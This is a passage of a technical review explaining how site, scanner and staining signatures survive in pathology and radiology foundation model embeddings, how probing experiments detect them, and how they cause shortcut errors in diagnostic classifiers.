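# Site, scanner and staining signatures in medical foundation model embeddings

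## How hospitals and scanners leave traces in medical images

A foundation model for medical images is a large neural network trained on many images, usually without diagnostic labels, that other teams then reuse for many tasks. Pathology models use microscope images of thin tissue slices, and radiology models use X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. The model's encoder turns each image into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. A hospital or company can then build a diagnostic model by training a small classifier on these embeddings. Embeddings reflect the disease in the image, but also the laboratory that prepared the tissue, the machine that took the picture and the machine's settings. A classifier can come to depend on this technical information instead of on the disease.

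A *site signature* is any information in an image or embedding that reveals which hospital or laboratory it came from. A *batch effect* is a systematic technical difference between groups of samples that were processed separately. An *acquisition shift* is a change in images caused by the scanner, stain or settings rather than the patient, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Hospitals also treat different people, so a site signature can include more than technical effects. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) traces site signatures to both batch effects and true biological differences between patient groups. Papers differ in how they use "batch effect". *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology* (Schmitt, Maron and colleagues, 2021) extends the term to biological variables such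 as patient age, while *CohortFinder*, which presents a software tool for dividing up image collections, uses it only for technical differences.

### From tissue to pixels

Most of the slides in this field are stained with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), two dyes that color cell nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding cytoplasm pink. *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories prepare tissue before staining. A fixative, usually 10% formalin, hardens the tissue. Alcohol baths of rising strength then remove the water, xylene removes the alcohol, and hot paraffin soaks in and sets into a block. Tissue left in the fixative too long can absorb dye differently, which changes its color in the final image. Some samples are frozen instead, and frozen and formalin-fixed sections each have their own artifacts.

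A slicing machine called a microtome then cuts the block into sections 2 to 5 micrometers thick. Each laboratory sets its own thickness, and according to *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, the technician's skill, the blade and machine wear add further variation. In *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, Inoue and Yagi (2020) report that the usual thickness is 3 to 4 micrometers in Japan and 4 to 5 in the United States, but warn that these are targets few people check. A thicker section looks darker and less clear. Its nuclei overlap, as *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, a primer for computer scientists, explains, and careless cutting can leave folds that show up as dark bands.

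Staining varies even within one laboratory. Inoue and Yagi cite an experiment in which the ratio of hematoxylin to eosin in the same tissue differed by 0.47% on average between stainings on the same day, and by 8.32% between stainings on different days. *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* reports that a dye-absorbing test film took up stain in almost exact proportion to the duration of staining. Dye concentration, acidity and temperature also affect the result, as do pathologists' preferences, since some like a darker background and others a pale one with sharp nuclei. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* found hematoxylin intensities from 0.57 to 3.10 and eosin intensities from 0.46 to 2.20 in the SurGen slide collection, roughly a fivefold range for each dye. Human vision compensates for much of this variation, but an encoder receives the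 raw color values.

The scanner then picks focus points across the glass, photographs the tissue in small squares or strips, and stitches these into a whole-slide image. One pixel usually covers about 0.5 micrometers (20× magnification) or 0.25 micrometers (40×), according to the survey *Computational pathology*. The optics and sensor affect sharpness and noise. Every vendor also applies its own proprietary color calibration, and even two models from one company can render colors differently. In the public MITOS-ATYPIA-14 dataset, the same slides had a pink cast when scanned on an Aperio scanner and a purple cast when scanned on a Hamamatsu scanner.

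A whole-slide image can reach 10 gigapixels, so the file needs compression, commonly JPEG. JPEG discards fine detail block by block, and the quality setting determines how much texture survives and how visible the block edges are. This loss is enough to change an embedding. *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) compares the embeddings of original and compressed tiles in three pathology encoders, and finds that JPEG changed the embeddings more than a neural compressor that needed half the storage. Inoue and Yagi also list the viewing software and the display as causes of color variation, but these affect only what the pathologist sees on screen, not the stored file that the encoder uses.

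Schmitt and colleagues tried to separate the laboratory's effect from the scanner's, using melanoma slides from German institutes. Among four institutes whose slides were scanned on the same type of machine, a network still predicted the institute with 97.9% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes). Because the scanner type was the same, slide preparation probably explains the result, though the institutes' patients may also have differed. The team also digitized 54 slides from one institute on two scanners, and the network identified the scanner correctly every time. They had first shrunk one scanner's images slightly to match the pixel sizes, and rescaling leaves its own trace, which may account for some of that accuracy. The network could also partly predict when slides were prepared. For slides made two years apart at one institution, balanced accuracy ranged from 56.1%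 to 83.5%, against 50% for guessing, so a hospital's signature can drift over time.

### X-ray, CT and MRI

Radiology images depend on equipment just as much as images of stained slides do. In a chest X-ray, radiation passes through the body onto a detector, whose response function sets the gray value that a given dose produces. The manufacturer's software then adjusts the contrast and sharpens the edges. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* describes a COVID-19 classifier that worked at a second institution when the detectors at both had the same type of response function, but failed when the types differed. The image may also contain objects unrelated to the lungs, such as the small letters marking the patient's left or right side. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*,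 found that these letters strongly influenced a network's prediction of which hospital an image came from.

A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles and computes cross-sections of the body. The tube voltage changes the contrast between tissues, and the dose changes the noise. Slice thickness and the reconstruction kernel, a filter used in the computation, determine how smooth or grainy the same lung looks. CT brightness has a physical scale with water at zero, but ordinary MRI brightness has no such scale, so the same tissue can get different values on two scanners, or on one scanner under two protocols. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* also lists patient motion and missing image sequences as disturbances, and found no extractable robustness measurement in any of the 213 studies in its sample.

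### From a slide to an embedding

An ordinary encoder can't process 10 gigapixels at once, so software cuts each slide into tiles. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used square tiles 256 pixels wide at 0.5 micrometers per pixel, so each covered about an eighth of a millimeter of tissue on each side. The average number of tiles per slide ranged from about 2,500 to 11,300, depending on the hospital. Each tile holds about 197,000 color values. The pathology model UNI reduces these to 1,024 numbers, and another, Virchow, reduces them to 1,280.

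Developers train such encoders by self-supervision, in which the training task comes from the images themselves rather than from human labels. SimCLR makes two altered views of each image by cropping, flipping and recoloring it. Training adjusts the network so that the embeddings of the two views lie close together and those of other images lie farther away. DINOv2, the method behind UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath, uses two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher". Each processes a different view of the same image, and training changes the student's weights until its output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The method also hides parts of the image from the student, which is trained to match the teacher's output for those parts.

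After this training, many users freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a classifier on its embeddings. This takes fewer labels and less computing time, but it also preserves everything the training put into the embeddings, including unwanted information.

Embeddings are useful because the distance between them serves as a measure of likeness. For two embeddings u and v with n numbers each, the Euclidean distance is

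d(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²].

Cosine similarity, the other common measure, divides the dot product u·v by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It compares only their directions, and equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. Image search, clustering and nearest-neighbor classification depend on measures like these.

In a simplified model, an embedding is the sum of a biological part b and a technical part t, which carries the site signature and is perpendicular to b. The squared distance between two tiles is then ‖b₁ − b₂‖² + ‖t₁ − t₂‖². For two tumor tiles from different hospitals, the first term is small and the second is large. For a tumor tile and a normal tile from the same hospital, the first term is large and the second is small. If the technical difference between hospitals is larger than the biological difference between tumor and normal tissue, a tumor tile will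 be closer to normal tiles from its own hospital than to tumor tiles from other hospitals. Real embeddings do not split this neatly, but Kömen and colleagues observed a similar pattern in which tumor tiles from another hospital were about as far from a reference tumor tile as normal tiles from the same hospital were.

### Why training captures technical structure

The self-supervised task rewards any feature that two views of a tile share and that distinguishes the tile from others, whether or not the feature relates to disease. A cluster of tumor cells may appear in one view and be cropped out of the other. The stain, section thickness, scanner sharpness and compression pattern usually run through the whole tile, so they appear in both views, and they differ from hospital to hospital. They can therefore be more reliable than the tissue for matching views.

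Augmentation, which randomly alters the views, works against this. If training recolors each view independently, hue becomes a poor guide to which views belong together. But augmentation helps only with the properties it varies, so recoloring alone does little about blur, noise or compression.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found support for this account in 47 frozen encoders for everyday photographs. A linear classifier on the embeddings could predict the JPEG quality, the sharpening and the amount of resizing, with more than 80% accuracy in some models, compared with 17% to 33% for guessing. To test for traces of the camera, they masked 95% of each photograph, which removed nearly all recognizable content, and the embeddings still predicted the manufacturer better than chance. Models trained to match images with captions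 had the strongest traces overall, and the experiments suggest that this is because their training used weak augmentation.

Self-supervised encoders generally had the weakest traces of processing, which counts in favor of pathology models, since most are trained this way. But pink-and-purple tissue tiles differ from one another far less than photographs of birds and cars do, so technical differences probably make up a larger share of what a model can learn from tissue.

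### TCGA and CAMELYON

Much of the evidence in pathology comes from two public collections. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) and a sister institute started one of them, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), in 2006 as a genomics program. NCI's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)* reports over 20,000 cancer and matched normal samples from 33 cancer types. Hospitals, biobanks and companies supplied the tissue, and each sample's barcode contains a code for its tissue source site. Code 02, for instance, stands for brain tumors from the MD Anderson cancer center. Each slide therefore comes with a site label, but because the code identifies both the cancer type and the institution, researchers have to merge codes to study the institution alone.

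In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) found that 8,579 slides came from 141 sites. Just 24 institutions supplied more than 74% of the slides, and 57 supplied only one type of cancer. For slides from those 57, any feature that identifies the site also identifies the cancer type.

CAMELYON covers only one organ and one disease, which leaves less room for biological differences between centers than in TCGA. It contains 1,399 H&E slides of sentinel lymph nodes, the nodes that cancer cells from a breast tumor are most likely to reach first, with labels for metastases. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes the dataset, which combines slides from five Dutch centers for two competitions. CAMELYON16 has 399 slides from the university hospitals in Nijmegen (Radboud) and Utrecht,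 and CAMELYON17 has 200 from each of the five centers.

The choice of centers determines whether a comparison within CAMELYON can separate the effects of laboratory and scanner model. Radboud used the same scanner model for its own slides and those from two other hospitals, Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate, so the scanner model cannot explain differences among those three. Utrecht used a Hamamatsu scanner, and the laboratory LabPON used a Philips scanner whose files also needed a separate converter. CAMELYON16 only allows a comparison of Radboud with Utrecht, which mixes the effects of laboratory and scanner. The difference is visible in the sample tiles in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), where those from Utrecht are markedly more purple.

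### Early findings and the hope for a cure

Researchers knew before foundation models that a neural network could identify the hospital an image came from. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained one that assigned more than 99.9% of chest X-rays from two US hospital systems to the right system, and in 2021 Howard and colleagues showed that the source sites of TCGA slides were nearly as easy to identify. Dehkharghanian and colleagues identified the right site for 70% of slides from the largest contributors, using features from a network trained on everyday photographs rather than tissue. Training sets then grew from about 10,000 slides for the early foundation model HIPT to 3.1 million for Virchow2, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. Kömen and colleagues nevertheless found in 2024 that all the pathology models they tested still carried site signatures.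 de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found the same for ten models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, as did Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) for twenty in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. Many researchers had expected exposure to so many stains and scanners to make encoders insensitive to them. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* still gives this exposure as a reason to expect foundation models to be more robust than networks trained on photographs, which could be true even if they retain site signatures.

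## Reading hospital and scanner from frozen pathology embeddings

To test whether embeddings contain a site signature, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the site from the embedding alone. The encoder stays frozen, so the probe can succeed only if the information is already in the embedding. The probe's accuracy is easy to inflate or misread, and it depends heavily on how researchers choose the patients and split the data.

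### How a probing experiment works

Experimenters first look for sites with similar patients. If one hospital supplied mostly breast tumors and another mostly lung tumors, a probe could predict the hospital from the organ alone. Kömen and colleagues therefore used a single cancer type, squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, from five TCGA sites, with one slide per patient and 37 to 50 patients per site. These patients were well matched, but not perfectly. Eleven of the 38 from one site, the company Indivumed, had stage IIIB disease, compared with three at the other four sites combined, so more advanced tumors could account for a little of the site signal. Their second dataset, CAMELYON16, came from two hospitals.

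The team sampled about 50,000 tiles per site, spread evenly over the slides, so that no site dominated. They then split the data by patient, using 60% of patients for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing.

Dividing by patient matters because tiles from one slide share a tissue block, staining run and scan. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe can score well by recognizing the slide rather than the hospital. *AI slipping on tiles* (2019) found that this mistake inflates accuracy in ordinary diagnostic tasks. The inflation was up to 41 percentage points, according to a summary by Zhang, Kang and colleagues in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026). Embeddings do contain enough detail to recognize a slide this way. When Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the patient from the embedding of a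 whole TCGA slide, the classifiers were right 14.0% of the time with one encoder and 20.3% with another, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among roughly 320 patients.

The encoder then turns each tile into an embedding z, and the experimenters train a classifier on pairs of embeddings and site labels. Kömen and colleagues used three types:

- A nearest-centroid classifier averages the training embeddings from each site, and assigns a new tile to the site whose average is closest.
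- A k-nearest-neighbor (k-NN) classifier finds the k training embeddings closest to the new tile, here five, and takes a majority vote of their sites.
- A linear probe computes a score for each site s, w_s · z + b_s, and picks the site with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights w_s and the constant b_s.

Nearest-centroid and k-NN classifiers depend on distance across the whole embedding, so they work well only if the site accounts for a sizable part of that distance. A linear probe can put all its weight on one direction. Suppose differences in tissue place any two tiles about 10 units apart, and tiles from two hospitals also differ by a constant 1 unit in a direction in which tissue doesn't vary. A linear probe can then identify the hospital every time, but k-NN does little better than guessing, because tiles from different hospitals are √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05 units apart instead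 of 10, which hardly changes which tiles are nearest neighbors.

Finally, the experimenters compare the accuracy with chance, which is 50% for two equally represented sites and 20% for five. In a stricter control, they shuffle the site labels at random and repeat the whole experiment. If accuracy does not fall to chance, something other than the site is helping the probe. All of a patient's tiles have to receive the same shuffled label. Then, if a patient's tiles appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can still beat chance by recognizing the patient, which reveals the leak. Shuffling tile by tile hides the leak because recognizing the patient no longer helps predict the label. Kömen and colleagues reported no shuffled control, though they divided the data by patient, which already prevents the most obvious leak. The small number of patients is a more serious limit, since the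 lung test set had about 15,000 tiles per site but these came from only 11 to 15 patients.

### Nine encoders, seven sites

The nine encoders had between 11 million and 1.1 billion parameters and were trained on between about 6,000 and 1.5 million slides. Linear probes identified the hospital almost perfectly on CAMELYON16 and with over 90% accuracy for most encoders on the five lung sites. Stain normalization, which adjusts tile colors to a common reference, lowered the accuracies but left them far above chance.

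The distance-based classifiers (nearest-centroid and k-NN) did less well but still exceeded 90% on CAMELYON16 and 75% on the lung sites for most encoders. Their results also varied more between encoders. They recovered less site information from Virchow than from UNI, Prov-GigaPath or Phikon, even though linear probes could predict the site from all four. Virchow's embeddings evidently contain the site signature, but it contributes less to the distances between tiles.

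Kömen and colleagues examined those distances directly for four encoders, measuring how far one randomly chosen CAMELYON16 tumor tile was from 1,000 tiles on the same slide, 5,000 tiles from five other slides at the same hospital, and 5,000 from five slides at the other hospital. Half of each group were tumor tiles and half normal. On the same slide, the tumor tiles were clearly closer than the normal ones. On other slides the two kinds largely overlapped, even within the same hospital, so some of the problem is variation between slides. The hospital also contributed, since the nearest tiles from the other hospital were noticeably farther away than the nearest from the same one. A single reference tile is weak evidence, but the finding is consistent with the k-NN results, which are based on many thousands of tiles.

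The team also used principal component analysis to test how prominent the signature is. This method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They repeated the k-NN experiment on the lung tiles using only the leading components. Ten components nearly matched the accuracy of the full embedding for UNI and Phikon, while CTransPath and Virchow needed 20 to 30. The signature is therefore part of the largest variation in the data, where a classifier can easily find it.

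The site signature is spread across many components, which makes it hard to remove. The researchers measured how well each component alone separated pairs of sites, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a random tile from one site scores higher than a random tile from the other, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. Many of the largest components separated the sites well, but so did many smaller ones, and the pattern differed between encoders.

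### Comparing the center with the cancer type

High center accuracy is easier to judge alongside the accuracy for something medically relevant, and de Jong and colleagues predicted both from the same embeddings. They chose five cancer types and five TCGA centers, then took ten slides from each available combination and ten tiles from each slide, 2,000 tiles in all. Always guessing the largest center would be correct for at most a quarter of the tiles. The table shows results for six of the encoders with logistic regression, a linear classifier.

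| Encoder | Accuracy for center | Accuracy for cancer type |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.993 | 0.83 |
| EXAONEPath | 0.987 | 0.81 |
| Virchow2 | 0.957 | 0.79 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.948 | 0.77 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.934 | 0.71 |
| Virchow | 0.932 | 0.73 |

The probes predicted the center more accurately than the cancer type for every encoder. This comparison somewhat favors the center, because some tiles may show too little relevant tissue for anyone to tell the cancer type, while every tile has gone through the center's staining and scanning. Encoders with higher center accuracy also tended to have higher cancer-type accuracy, and de Jong and colleagues ask whether the cancer-type classifiers were partly relying on the center. This is possible because not every center supplied every cancer type, so knowing the center rules out some cancer types.

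Their division of the data is a weak point. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four, but the paper does not say that tiles from the same slide stayed in the same part. If the team assigned tiles at random, the training set would on average have included about seven of the nine other tiles from a test tile's slide. Both the center and cancer-type accuracies could then be too high, because a probe that recognizes the slide gets both answers right. Slide recognition alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the two columns. Kömen and colleagues obtained accuracies above 90% after splitting by patient, which also suggests that a stricter split would lower these figures without changing the finding.

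The two teams then collaborated on *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, published in a journal in June 2026. Linear probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy across the study's 20 encoders, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. The probes were tested on held-out tiles, with 20 repetitions on each of three datasets, so the results do not depend on the peculiarities of CAMELYON or of one TCGA cancer type.

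Combining tiles into an embedding for the whole slide does not remove the signature either. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the source site of 6,756 TCGA slides. The AUROC was 0.955 when they averaged tile embeddings from the encoder CONCH, and 0.980 with TITAN, an encoder built to represent whole slides. These figures probably overstate the technical signature, because TCGA site codes also depend on the cancer type, and a probe that detects lung tissue can rule out most of the codes.

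### Naming the scanner within one type of blood cell

Tissue differences between sites are hard to rule out when each tile contains many cells of several kinds. Ruling them out is easier with blood smears, because software can crop out individual cells and experts can label each by type. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) used four public collections of white blood cell images, each from different equipment. One came from a CellaVision DM96, an automated blood-smear analyzer, and another from a smartphone and an Olympus microscope.

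They first drew 79 images of each of five cell types from each collection, so that a probe could not exploit some collections having more neutrophils than others. Linear probes on 11 encoders identified the scanner with 99.0% to 100% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. The encoders included models for blood cells, models for tissue and models trained on everyday photographs. Probes for cell type, the intended label for these images, were 78.2% to 97.1% accurate.

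A stricter test limited the probe to one cell type at a time, such as neutrophils, so it could not use the mix of cells to identify the scanner. Its accuracy in choosing between four scanners still averaged 99.0%, compared with 25% when the labels were shuffled.

The experiment rules out cell type as the explanation, but it does not fully isolate the scanner, because each "scanner" is an entire dataset with its own laboratory, stain, preparation and patients. The training and test sets are split by image because some datasets do not identify patients, so cells from one person may appear in both sets. The shuffled control cannot rule out this leak because, without patient identifiers, the shuffling could not keep each person's cells together.

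Sharma and Tapadiva also tested whether encoders with a more readable scanner signature fail more often on new equipment. They trained cell-type classifiers on the CellaVision images and applied them to the other three datasets. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed cells and false alarms for each cell type and averages over the types. All 15 encoders in this larger test scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on the CellaVision images, but scores dropped by 34% to 72% on the other datasets. The classifiers also became overconfident, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy rising from 0.4 to 35 percentage points.

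Results on the original dataset poorly predicted which encoders would perform well on new datasets. DinoBloom-L, a blood-cell encoder, ranked first on the original dataset but tenth of 15 on MLL23, even though its training data had included MLL23. Its macro-F1 there was 0.552, and the best encoder's was 0.704. Scanner decodability was also a poor predictor. Its Spearman rank correlation with the drop in performance on new datasets was about −0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1.

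### Why decodability ranks tissue encoders but not blood-cell encoders

In tissue, encoders whose embeddings predict the center more accurately tend to score lower on robustness. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* covers 20 encoders on 20,400 CAMELYON tiles, with center accuracies between 0.91 and 1.00. These accuracies had a correlation of −0.94 with CRoMa, a robustness score that is high when a tile lies closer to tiles with the same biology from other centers than to tiles with different biology from its own center.

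The type of probe probably explains part of the contrast. The tissue study used k-NN, which is sensitive to how much of the distance between tiles comes from the medical center. The blood-cell study used linear probes, which can reach 100% accuracy on a signature that is consistent but small. Linear accuracy near 100% is therefore possible whether the scanner dominates an encoder's embeddings or is a minor detail in them, as the comparison of Virchow with UNI already suggested.

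The blood-cell scores also varied very little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Each test set had 474 images, so the whole range from 99.0% to 100% amounts to about five images. With only 11 encoders, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.6 in either direction before chance is an unlikely explanation. The result of −0.09 is therefore compatible with no relationship or a moderate one.

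The outcomes differ too. CRoMa and k-NN accuracy are both computed from the same distances between the same tiles, so they were likely to agree. The blood-cell study measured errors on new datasets, and these errors depend on the direction in which a new scanner moves the embeddings. A shift across the boundary between lymphocytes and neutrophils makes the classifier mistake one for the other, but a shift parallel to it does no harm, however easily a probe can detect it. Something like this happened with the encoder DinoBloom-B on MLL23, where the classifier labeled 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils and only 16% correctly. With DINOv2-B, an encoder for everyday photographs, it labeled 82% of lymphocytes correctly on the same images.

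These explanations are compatible, and the published experiments do not show how much each contributes. A k-NN probe for the scanner on the same blood cells would take little work and start to separate them. Until then, near-perfect linear accuracy is best treated as evidence only of whether a signature is present, while k-NN accuracy on a large multi-center dataset can also help to compare encoders.

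### What a probe proves

A probe that succeeds on patients kept out of its training data shows that a simple classifier can predict the site label from the embedding, but not which differences between sites make this possible. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) makes this point about a chest X-ray collection without verified hospital labels, where a probe can only predict stand-ins such as the folder an image came from. Even a verified hospital label combines differences in staining, scanning and local patients. Kömen and colleagues accept that unknown biological differences may explain part of their result, and a diagnostic model might have good reason to use those differences.

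A probe also doesn't show that the encoder learned the signature in training. In brain MRI, *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) predicted the site just as well from an untrained network, and about as well from a shrunken copy of the raw scan. Something similar may be true of stained tissue, where the purple cast of a hospital's slides is visible before any encoder processes them. On CAMELYON, a k-NN probe predicted the center with 0.91 accuracy from the embeddings of DINOv2-B, which had no special training on tissue. Training on pathology images can still strengthen or weaken the signature, but measuring that effect requires a comparison with the raw image or an untrained network.

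A probe that reads the center from an embedding does not prove that a diagnostic model uses that signature. Self-supervised training can be expected to leave the center readable, but a tumor tissue classifier may give it no weight. Testing this requires an intervention whose effect on the diagnosis can be measured. Sharma and Tapadiva removed the three main directions that separated their four blood-cell datasets and retrained the cell-type classifiers. Macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.063 on datasets the classifiers had not been trained on and did not fall on the training dataset, so the classifiers had been relying partly on those directions. The gain was 0.145 for the small version of DINOv2 and close to zero for BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and captions, although probes could identify the scanner almost perfectly from both. Kömen and colleagues instead built training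 sets in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis. Virchow and UNI, whose signatures were among the easiest for linear probes to read, were slightly more robust than the older and smaller encoder Ciga.

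## How a site signature becomes a wrong prediction

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. This procedure does not distinguish signs of disease from signs of the hospital. If most tumor slides in the training data come from one hospital and most normal slides from another, the hospital's stain predicts the label, and putting weight on the stain reduces the training error. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines shortcut learning as the use of factors that are predictive in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes shortcut learning from a spurious correlation, which can exist in a dataset without any classifier using it.

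### A worked example with two features

Suppose an encoder turns each tile into two numbers, a biology feature and a site feature. The biology feature averages +1 in tumor tiles and −1 in normal tiles, with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap. The site feature averages +1 at hospital A and −1 at hospital B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the training data, all tumor tiles come from A and all normal tiles come from B, in equal numbers. The site feature then has the same class averages as the biology feature but less spread, so it predicts the training labels better.

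If both features are independent and normally distributed within each class, the best linear classifier weights each one by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance. The difference is 2 for both features, and the variances are 1 and 0.25. The weights are therefore 2 and 8, or 1 and 4 after rescaling:

score = biology + 4 × site.

A positive score means tumor. Tumor tiles from A have an average score of 1 + 4 = 5. The variance of the score is 1 + 4² × 0.25 = 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. The average tumor tile lies 2.24 standard deviations above the cutoff, so the classifier gets about 99% of tiles right.

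Suppose the link reverses, so that the tumor tiles come from B and the normal tiles from A. Tumor tiles now have an average score of 1 − 4 = −3, 1.34 standard deviations on the wrong side of the cutoff, and accuracy falls to about 9%. A classifier that used only the biology feature would get 84% right in both situations. At a third hospital whose site feature averages zero, the original classifier would get 67% right, still worse than using biology alone.

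A partial link between hospital and diagnosis does less harm than a complete one. Suppose that five of every six tumor tiles come from hospital A, five of every six normal tiles come from hospital B, and the classifier can identify the hospital without error. Knowing that a tile comes from A then gives odds of only 5 to 1 in favor of tumor, which strong biological evidence can outweigh. The best classifier gets about 96% of tiles right in the two common combinations (tumor from A, normal from B) and 58% in the two rare ones. The rare tiles limit how much weight the classifier can give the hospital because they are counterexamples, which are absent when the link is complete.

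### Training sets with a built-in link

Kömen and colleagues created this situation with real tissue. They took seven tumor slides and seven normal slides from each of the two CAMELYON16 hospitals, with 2,500 tiles per slide. They assembled four training sets of 30,000 tiles, in which the link between hospital and label ranged from absent to complete. The test set was the same for all four and had the opposite link.

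| Set | Radboud tumor | Radboud normal | Utrecht tumor | Utrecht normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, no link | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Training, weak link | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Training, strong link | 12,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Training, complete link | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Test | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

They trained linear probes to separate tumor from normal tissue, using embeddings from the same nine frozen encoders as in their site-prediction experiment. Probes trained on the balanced set were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy dropped markedly with the strong link, and with the complete link it fell below the 50% expected from guessing, to under 20% for some encoders. A score that far below 50% means the probe was sorting tiles by hospital.

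The worked example, in which the site was the better predictor, does not fully explain this result. The balanced probes show that tumor is easy to recognize in CAMELYON16 tiles, so a probe trained on the complete-link set could have matched nearly all the labels from biology alone. Kömen and colleagues suggest *availability* as the explanation, citing earlier work in which networks relied on features that were easy to pick up over others that predicted better. Networks that classify photographs, for example, often rely on texture or background. A linear probe usually starts with small weights, and each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature. A feature that varies a lot therefore gains influence early, and once it predicts the training labels well, little error remains to strengthen the others. The site signature has this advantage because it is among the largest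 sources of variation in these embeddings.

The experiment's 10,000 test tiles come from only four slides, two from each hospital, at 2,500 tiles per slide. The team repeated the training five times on the same splits, so the reported spread does not show how much the result depends on the choice of slides.

A second group later found the same collapse with newer encoders, including Virchow2, UNI2-h and H-optimus-1. In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 200 tiles from each CAMELYON16 slide, which spread the test set over more slides. They also reversed the hospitals' roles, so that Utrecht supplied the tumors in training. When hospital and label were completely linked in training, the AUROC on the reversed test set fell to nearly zero, so almost every tumor tile scored lower than almost every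 normal tile. In lung cancer slides from three TCGA sites, all the standard encoders ended below 0.5, the AUROC for guessing.

The same team also tested embeddings made from text. A general-purpose language model that accepts images described the tissue in each slide, under instructions to report only biological features, and a text encoder converted the descriptions into embeddings. A linear probe identified the hospital from these embeddings with 62% accuracy, compared with more than 99% for the pathology encoders. Tumor classifiers trained on the text embeddings lost no accuracy on CAMELYON16, even with the complete link. Confounded labels alone therefore do not guarantee the error, which also depends on what the embedding makes easy to use. The comparison somewhat favors the text embeddings, because the language model could already recognize tumor with 86% accuracy when asked directly,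 and its descriptions probably made the tumor very prominent.

A reversed test set is a worst case that few hospitals would encounter. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* used a milder test, in which each hospital contributed equal numbers from each class, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital would score 50%. The researchers trained classifiers on prostate biopsies from Radboud and Karolinska, raising the link between hospital and cancer from none to complete in ten steps. Averaged over the whole range, the loss of above-chance accuracy was 6.5% for the whole-slide encoder MOOZY, 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. On biopsies from a third source, the change ranged from a gain of 4.8% to a loss of 12.6%. Among 20 tile encoders, shortcut losses were smaller for those with a higher CRoMa score.

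### A malignant tile called normal

BIFOLD describes one such error from the 20-encoder study its researchers published in June 2026. A model that had learned to use the hospital signature as a shortcut labeled a clearly malignant tile as normal, with high confidence, because the tile came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue. The tile belonged to a research benchmark built from public data, so the label was not a patient's diagnosis.

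The mechanism predicts this high confidence. In the worked example, the log-odds of tumor are twice the score. A typical tumor tile from hospital B has a biology value of +1 and a site value of −1, which gives a score of −3 and log-odds of −6. The classifier therefore gives odds of about 400 to 1 that the tile is normal. It would classify the tile as tumor only if the biology value exceeded 4, which is three standard deviations above the tumor average. A laboratory that sent only uncertain cases to a pathologist for review would miss this error, because the classifier assigns the wrong label with high confidence.

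### Misleading neighbors from the same center

When every center supplies every class equally, a linear classifier gains little from putting weight on the site during training. A nearest-neighbor classifier has no weights to train and uses the whole embedding, so it can still make site-related errors on such data, and so can image search.

de Jong and colleagues measured how often this happens, using their TCGA tiles from five cancer types and five centers. When a k-NN classifier gets the cancer type wrong, the neighbors responsible are exactly those that belong to the predicted, incorrect type. The team counted how many of these came from the misclassified tile's own center, and called them *same-center confounders*. They limited the count to breast and colon cancer, the two types that all five centers had supplied. If the center had no effect on distance, one in five of the misleading neighbors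 would come from the tile's own center.

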